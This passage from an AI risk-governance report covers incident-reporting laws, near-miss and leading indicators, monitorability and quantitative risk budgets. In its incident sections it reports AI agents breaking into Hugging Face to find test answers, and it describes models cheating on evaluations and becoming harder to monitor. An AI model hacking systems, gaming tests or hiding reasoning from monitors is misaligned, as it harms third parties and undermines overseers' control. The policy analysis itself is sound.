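California's law defines four kinds of reportable event, and three of them require harm. Two require a death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more than the break-in caused.

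Only the fourth route can cover a near miss. It requires that a model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Events in a test designed to provoke such deception don't count, but OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so that exception may not apply. Even so, a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the law leaves much room to argue about what "materially" means. California officials said the breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organisation.

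Their reading is reasonable given the wording, but it means that California's official count for July could be zero, even though AI agents broke into another company's systems that month. A target based on that count would have the same weakness as a clean record. The same would be true in New York, because the final version of the RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

In Europe the answer depends on which text applies. A company that has to rebuild its servers has suffered harm to its property, but lawyers could dispute whether the harm was serious. The Act also mainly governs models on the EU market, so it covers the unreleased prototype less clearly than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, is clearer. Companies that sign it have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity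 breach involving their model. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that doesn't prove the law required it to.

Reporting deadlines also differ. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For high-risk systems, the EU Act allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. An international total of official reports would combine incidents reported under different rules, just as the Sendai total combines disaster deaths counted under different national definitions. The OECD's definition is the best starting point for a common one because it has a separate category for events that could have caused harm.

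### The US federal process

Washington responded faster to the visa applications than to the much more serious breach in July. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders said this process was "not optional," but Curi and colleagues noted that the statement specified no penalties.

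A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary guidance, with detailed definitions, on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. When Hoefer described the arrangements in early November, the process was still being designed and the federal government's demand had no stated penalties.

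The definitions are the most promising part of the guidance for counting near misses. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The Hugging Face breach is plainly a control incident under this wording, and the visa applications probably are. The behaviour that OpenAI noticed in May might have been at least a near miss.

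The definition generally excludes cases in which an outsider tricks a model into misbehaving. This makes sense for studying how models behave on their own, but a global target would need a second category for such attacks, since a catastrophe could begin either way. The counts will also depend heavily on how companies interpret "significant". If one company reports every form that a model submits by mistake and another reports only break-ins, the first will look more dangerous.

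The US government had weaker arrangements to build on. In December 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national AI incident database, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that other research groups had supported the idea. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share with one another information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how they used the agreement were unclear.

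### Proposals for compulsory near-miss reports

GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses as well as harm, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Governments would specify which records developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. Developers would have to produce plans to fix the failures, and regulators would check that developers carried out the plans and that other companies learned from the failures. GovAI also proposes trial "safe harbours" that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

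In July, Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agent had attacked it. With better tracing, it could have asked OpenAI directly. If OpenAI had been required to report the events of May and early July, a regulator might have asked about them before the breach, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented it.

The burden is a fair concern, because a law that required a full investigation of every suspicious transcript would overwhelm both the company and the regulator. Anthropic's wider search passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a second review and ended with the same four serious cases. Automated searches also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

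The NRC's analysts keep their workload manageable by closely examining only a small share of event reports. A regulator could do the same for AI if companies sent it short reports of every event above a low threshold and it chose a few to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

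Smaller developers are harder to include. The RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang object that these are poor indicators of how much freedom an agent has or what tools it can use. The original developer also can't see what happens when someone downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere. Matias and Zhang want the companies that deploy models to report too, with shared infrastructure to lower the cost. That would close a gap but bring in thousands of firms at once, so a target should start with the largest developers and publish later additions as a separate series.

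Liability is the hardest objection to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and when staff knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Such protection can be narrow, like the FAA's waiver for pilots, which excludes crimes and accidents. An AI version could stop a regulator from fining a company on the basis of its own prompt report, while still letting Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police claim for any damage. A broader exemption that blocked those claims would improve the statistics but leave victims to bear their own losses.

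Confidentiality can be protected mostly by limiting who sees which details. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible for a public document. A regulator could still receive the names and match the reports, then publish the totals and a short description of each case.

### What a precursor score would need

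To score AI near misses as precursors, analysts would need more than complete reports. They would first have to agree on a list of the outcomes to score against, and each outcome would need its own score. The NRC scores every event against one kind of accident, core damage, but AI near misses could lead to several. The Hugging Face breach, for example, might have led to agents shutting down hospital systems, or to an agent copying itself to computers that its developer did not control.

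They would then have to estimate the chance that each remaining safeguard would fail. Suppose three more safeguards had to fail before a breach cut off hospital care. If an analyst can say only that each had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the score could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. On the NRC's scale, that range runs from an event too minor to count as a precursor to one serious enough to report to Congress.

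Safeguards against AI agents are also unlikely to fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But an agent that gets past one safeguard while pursuing a goal will probably keep trying at the next. If getting past the first gives it an even chance at each of the other two, all three fail together once in 40 times (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Reactor models also have to allow for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables two pumps, but a flood, unlike an agent, does not search for ways past the remaining safeguards.

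Investigators could narrow some of this uncertainty. After the breach, METR set out what an inquiry should establish, including the conditions of the incident, which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Whether the agent would have done something worse matters most for a score. Researchers could study this by running the same model many times in a sealed copy of the original environment and counting how often it goes further. AISI's nine runs in 43 are a small example of such a count.

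To turn scores into a yearly rate, an authority would also need to measure how much agents had operated, as the NRC does with reactor-years. It might use hours of agent activity, recorded separately for tests with and without safeguards. The failure rates would need frequent updating, because a safeguard that held against one year's models may fail against the next year's. In the meantime, an authority could use a simpler measure, such as how many working safeguards remained in each event. This would only rank events, and it would treat weak and strong safeguards alike, but analysts could agree on it without inventing probabilities.

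Keeping incident records is more urgent than scoring them. When the NRC set up its programme in 1979, analysts could score events from 1969 onwards because the plants had already reported them. Analysts who build a usable model of AI accidents in 2030 will be able to score the events of 2026 only if companies have kept the transcripts.

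## Leading indicators of AI danger and of working safeguards

Even a complete incident record covers only what has already gone wrong, so governments that want to act earlier have to measure the conditions that come before an accident. The oil and chemical industries have argued about how to choose such measures since the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

### What the injury rate at Texas City missed

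On 23 March 2005, operators at the refinery were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid spilled into an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour caught fire. The 15 people who died were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers. Some had just come back from a lunch celebrating a month without a lost-time injury.

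Managers had relied on a low injury rate, which could not have revealed the faulty gauge or the silent alarm, but other data showed warning signs. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and that operators had let the liquid rise too high in most of the tower's earlier start-ups.

The Board recommended an industry standard for measuring process safety, the prevention of major leaks, fires and explosions. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). It sorts the indicators plants should track into four tiers.

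| Tier | What plants count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that kills someone, forces an evacuation or starts a costly fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak that causes a minor injury or a small fire |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled beyond its safe limit; a relief valve that has to open |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue inspections, unfinished training, late repairs |

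Companies report Tier 1 as a rate:

Tier 1 rate = Tier 1 events ÷ hours worked × 200,000

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with two events in 4 million hours has a rate of 0.1. Hiring more office staff would lower the rate without making the plant safer.

Tiers 1 and 2 of the standard are meant for publication and comparison between companies. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a plant's own use, because each plant sets its own safe limits and inspection schedules. The measures that give the earliest warning are therefore the hardest to add up across an industry, and a global AI target would have the same problem.

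The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009) that people worry too much about whether a measure is leading or lagging. A gas leak is a lagging sign of poor valve maintenance and a leading sign of an explosion. He thought it matters more whether the measure shows how well the controls on the relevant hazard are working. The injury rate at Texas City did not show this, whether it was called leading or lagging. Hopkins is right about the label, but timing still matters, because a warning that comes a day before an explosion leaves little time to plan repairs.

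### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

The evidence that leading indicators work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of safety climate, which is how seriously workers think their employer takes safety. A better climate was associated with fewer later injuries, but the correlation was only −0.24, which explains about 6 per cent of the variation. The correlation between earlier injuries and later climate was a little stronger, at −0.29, so a poor survey result may partly reflect past accidents.

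Lingard and colleagues (2017) tracked safety activities and injuries over time on a large Australian construction project. Activities such as safety talks sometimes came before a change in the injury rate and sometimes after it. Managers may hold more talks after people get hurt, so a rising number of talks can be a sign of trouble.

Both studies concern ordinary injuries. Testing an indicator against rare disasters requires a much larger record, which economists have for banking. Schularick and Taylor (2012) examined 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, a period that included 79 major banking crises. When lending had grown one standard deviation faster than usual, the chance of a crisis in a given year rose by about 2.8 percentage points, from a little under 4 per cent. This is a large increase, but more than nine in ten such years would still pass without a crisis, so a regulator who reacted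 to every warning would usually appear to have acted needlessly.

### What an AI indicator has to do

These cases suggest five tests for an AI indicator.

- It needs a causal path to harm. Someone should be able to write down the steps from a rise in the indicator to a catastrophe.
- It needs enough variation. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot show a change.
- It has to be timely, which for AI means available before a company starts using a model, including inside the company.
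- It has to be comparable over time, so that a score of 40 means the same thing in 2028 as in 2026.
- It needs a response fixed in advance, because after a bad result a company will have strong reasons to reinterpret it.

None of the current candidates passes all five.

### Dangerous-capability tests

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do something harmful. The UK's AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts.

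The number of steps a model completes on a cyber range has a clear causal link to harm, because a model that can take over a simulated company network may help someone take over a hospital's. But this number stops varying once models complete every step. AISI can switch to the share of attempts that succeed, which can still rise for a while, but it will eventually need a harder range, and the new scores will not continue the old series.

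Scores can also mislead before they reach the maximum. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of the institute's capability evaluations had cases of cheating, in which models exploited a flaw in the task or its environment instead of doing the task. Cheating normally makes a score less informative, but in hacking evaluations it may reveal more danger than an honest pass. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

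Whether tests are timely depends on what triggers them. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required a new test each time training compute rose fourfold. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. A company could therefore train a much more dangerous model without reaching the compute trigger, so regulators should also require tests at fixed intervals. Kasirzadeh also points out that a definition of catastrophe built around a single model doesn't cover attackers who combine several models that each look safe alone.

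### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a slow model gets no credit for taking all day. METR fits a curve to results on more than a hundred software tasks, which can be written as:

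Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent with a ten-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete a task of two and a half hours 80 per cent of the time.

Long tasks are scarce, so the estimates for strong models are imprecise. As early as November 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Models have become much more capable since, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are getting harder to measure.

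The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, a regulator who had tied a response to a particular horizon might act almost five months too early or too late.

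Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Uneven units are a good reason to distrust claims that progress has sped up by some exact amount. They matter less for a threshold, which only requires people to agree on what happens at one point on the scale.

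The horizon may be a poor predictor of performance outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI on their own research work. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a different capability index, which adds error, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer. The horizon is perhaps the most informative test in use for tracking progress, but it is among the least informative about how close any particular danger is.

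### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an indicator that companies can measure before a model has learned to do any useful work. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

Loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

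A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.9), or 41 per cent. A lower loss is better. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Most AI indicators have no such response fixed in advance.

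OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Some of the acceleration could be an artefact, since OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it does.

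On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the paper's figures for four OpenAI models, along with an index of their general capability.

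| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by 14 times as much as o3 did, but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but might have let through o3, the stronger model.

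Another drawback is that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. And because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share several of these worries but would still support a limit, because they think an incomplete brake is better than none. Their main concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. A company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would rather track how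 much of the work of building models is done by AI, and whether monitoring is improving.

Kaplan proposes a similar alternative. He would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and share the data with OpenAI and others. This combination is a better basis for a target than training loss. Training loss could still be included as an early warning, because a sudden fall in it shows up before the later stages of training begin.

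### How much of AI research AI does

If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Companies and outsiders have used at least three units so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts tasks. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Anthropic tests whether a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for an unreleased system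 called Model 2. An indicator that covered only public models would have missed the highest score.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Overall acceleration is the most useful quantity for a target, because it is the effect people are worried about, but it is also the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government could not base a binding limit on such a figure unless its own inspectors could see that evidence.

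### Safeguards and monitoring

All of these indicators describe the hazard. Governments also need to know whether the safeguards work, but they have much less data on this. One available measure is how long skilled testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request of a given kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing up to late 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The testers needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. They still found a jailbreak for every system they tested.

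That is real progress, but the number depends on who does the testing. Kasirzadeh notes that such exercises rely on the testers' skill and creativity, and a system that passes one may still fail against an attacker with a different idea. The measure also covers only the first discovery, and if someone posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it within minutes.

Another safeguard is monitoring. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

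Monitorability has no agreed unit. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) describe two substitutes that OpenAI researchers use: how well a model solves problems without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. They found that the first improves as pretraining loss falls. Falling pretraining loss may therefore indicate weakening oversight as well as growing capability, which is a further reason to track it. They call both substitutes imperfect. A model that could hide its reasoning might never do so, and a monitor that reads only actions may catch it if it does.

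| Indicator | Unit | Publisher | Recent result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Steps completed out of 32 | AISI | All 32, at least once in ten attempts | The score cannot rise further |
| Task length | Expert time at 50% success | METR | Steady trend, but levels uncertain by a factor of 2.3 | Weak link to real work |
| Pretraining loss | Average −ln(probability) | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI's falling by about 0.156 a year | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
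| AI's effect on AI research | Pace relative to the past | METR | About 2 times at Anthropic | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Safeguard robustness | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | AISI | From ten minutes to over seven hours | Depends on the testers |
| Monitorability | None agreed | AISI, OpenAI | Weakening | Only imperfect substitutes |

### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

A capability score alone cannot show whether risk is rising, because safeguards may be improving faster. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore pairs measurable signs of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, with measurable signs of how well safeguards work. It calls the first key risk indicators and the second key control indicators. If a risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. That level depends on the risk tolerance,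 which is the most risk that society will accept. Fixing any two of the risk level, the control level and the tolerance determines the third.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate one successful attack on a hospital a year by criminals using a particular model, and expects 200 criminal groups a year to try. The risk indicator is how often the model, with its safeguards off, gets through a range built like a hospital's network. The control indicator is the share of groups that the safeguards stop. If range results carried over to real hospitals, which a proper risk model would have to establish, then:

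Expected attacks = 200 × (1 − share stopped) × success rate on the range

Setting this equal to one gives the safeguards required at each level of capability.

| Success rate on the range | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 40% | 98.75% |
| 80% | about 99.4% |
| 100% | 99.5% |

Suppose the current model succeeds at hacking 10 per cent of the time and its safeguards stop 95 per cent of the groups that try to misuse it, while the next model succeeds 40 per cent of the time. With the same safeguards, the expected number of attacks would rise from one a year to four. With safeguards that stop 99 per cent of groups, it would fall to 0.8 a year, even though the new model is better at hacking.

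The stricter level also takes more testing to prove. By the rule of three, a company's safeguards would need to stop all of 60 test groups to show with 95 per cent confidence that they stop at least 95 per cent of such groups. To show 98.75 per cent with the same confidence, they would need to stop all of 240.

The wording of the control indicator matters just as much. If the safeguards stop 98.75 per cent of attempts rather than 98.75 per cent of groups, and each group makes ten independent attempts, about 12 per cent of groups will get through. The regulator would then face more than nine attacks a year while the company reported that it had met its target.

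The response should be equally specific. If the success rate reaches 40 per cent and the company cannot show that it stops 98.75 per cent of groups, it does not release the model. Campos and colleagues concede that there are few safeguards against the most serious AI risks, so holding back the capability will often be the only option. For a global target, every model above the threshold has to meet the requirement, because criminals will use whichever one is least protected. If anyone can download that model's weights, criminals can remove its safeguards altogether.

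### Checking indicators without a catastrophe

Nobody has validated an AI indicator against catastrophes, because there have been none. Schularick and Taylor could test credit growth against 79 financial crises in 14 countries, where lending had often grown at different rates. AI researchers have only a few years of data from a handful of companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus even on how to manage these risks.

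Validating an indicator would be even harder if companies responded well to it. If every high hacking score led a company to strengthen its safeguards, high scores might never come before an attack. An analyst looking back would then find no connection between scores and attacks, and could wrongly conclude that the indicator was useless.

Researchers can still test individual links in the chain from indicator to catastrophe. They could check whether models that do well on a cyber range also break into real networks whose owners have agreed to the attempt, or whether fewer real users get past a model's safeguards when testers take longer to do so. Naam's comparison was a check of this kind, and the time horizon did badly. An indicator that passed would deserve more trust, but researchers would still have to use judgement to link a successful attack to a catastrophe.

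## Setting a probability target by modelling risk

US nuclear regulators once argued that no reactor accident could harm the public, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers. No large reactor had ever had such an accident, but regulators now had to estimate its probability numerically to show that it was low enough to accept.

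In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of the probability of a meltdown. Its researchers had broken a meltdown into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. The attempt was controversial, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, in which the French non-profit SaferAI describes similar work on AI. One technical adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC rejected part of the findings in 1979. But the study had also concluded that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such an event.

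A government with a model like this for AI could aim to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. It could then check its progress every year, even if no catastrophe had ever happened.

### Limits for accidents that rarely happen

Regulators in several fields already use limits of this kind.

| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
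| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| EU insurance | Losses that exhaust an insurer's capital | 1 in 200 a year |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the UK and aviation limits as precedents for AI. When a plant's risk falls between the two UK figures, its operator has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The US core damage figure supports a broader safety goal, adopted by the NRC in 1986, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million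 a year.

These limits are too low to check by waiting for accidents. By the rule of three, showing that core damage happens less than once per 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 316 years for the 95 US reactors. An aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

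### What the estimates rest on

Engineers work instead from parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

A manufacturer can confirm the figure of 1 in 1,000 on a test bench within months. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, along with precursor data from real plants.

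The multiplication is reliable only if nothing disables several parts at once. In 2011 one tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is two and a half times the US limit, although many of those reactors ran under other countries' rules.

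Assumptions about how people will respond can also be wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could trigger software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, but two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. A hurricane model simulates thousands of years of storms, based on physics and past weather. It places each storm on a map of insured buildings and uses engineering studies and past claims to estimate the damage. These three parts correspond to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the model simulates 10,000 years, the 50th largest annual loss has a 1 in 200 chance of being reached in any year. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss that rare.

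Insurers adopted these models widely after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Recent claims had led them to expect much smaller losses, and several went bankrupt. But insurers find cyberattacks harder to model than storms. A flaw in widely used software can affect organisations anywhere, while a hurricane damages only one region. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warns that one attack can hit many organisations at once, which increases the losses an insurer may face.

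AI developers have much less to build on. No part of a frontier model has a failure rate that stays roughly constant for decades, and developers can't use physics to predict how criminals will use next year's model. With cybercrime, they are closest to the insurers' position, because companies and police at least have records of past attacks and losses.

### Sharing out a risk budget

A risk budget divides a total tolerance among the sources of risk. Aviation regulators arrived at one in a billion per flight hour in roughly this way. Past records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed all systems together one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the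 total.

Suppose governments will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and ten developers build frontier models. An equal split gives each developer 1 in 100,000:

10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001

This sum is an upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, whether or not the developers' risks are independent. If they are independent, the chance is less than 0.01 per cent lower than the sum. If all ten developers share a flaw and would fail together, the chance is only 1 in 100,000, but there would then be ten failures in the same year.

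Independence matters far more when estimating each developer's risk. Suppose attackers make one serious attempt a year to misuse a developer's model, and five safeguards stand in their way. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently, all five fail once in 100,000 attempts and the developer stays within its share. But if attackers who beat the first safeguard have an even chance of beating each of the others, as in the earlier example of AI agents, all five fail once in 160 attempts (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 625 times the developer's share. A regulator who added up ten shares while wrongly assuming independent safeguards would greatly underestimate the total risk. The shares could also miss attacks that combine models from two developers, since neither developer would count the whole risk.

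If five more developers entered and each received a share of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would rise to 1.5 in 10,000, 50% more than governments had agreed to. To keep to the original tolerance, governments would have to cut every developer's share to 1 in 150,000, including those of companies that had already built their safeguards. A developer outside the scheme could add more risk than all five new entrants. If its risk were 1 in 1,000, the total would be 11 times the tolerance even if the original ten kept to their shares.

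Some companies' policies would make this worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks indicate that they consider how much their models add to the risk from competitors' models. This is reasonable for one company's decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if one of ten developers ran a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other nine relaxed their safeguards to match, the total would reach about 1 in 100. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns each company's own procedures.

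The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also less strict for AI than for the nuclear industry. The nuclear limit applies to core damage, which may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island. If the AI catastrophe would kill 10 per cent of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the level that UK nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an average of 80,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the yearly toll that governments reported from all disasters except COVID-19 in 2015–2024.

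### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for producing the estimate that a budget needs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set it out in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
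4. Choose key risk indicators, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

For cyberattacks, the factors multiply:

Expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

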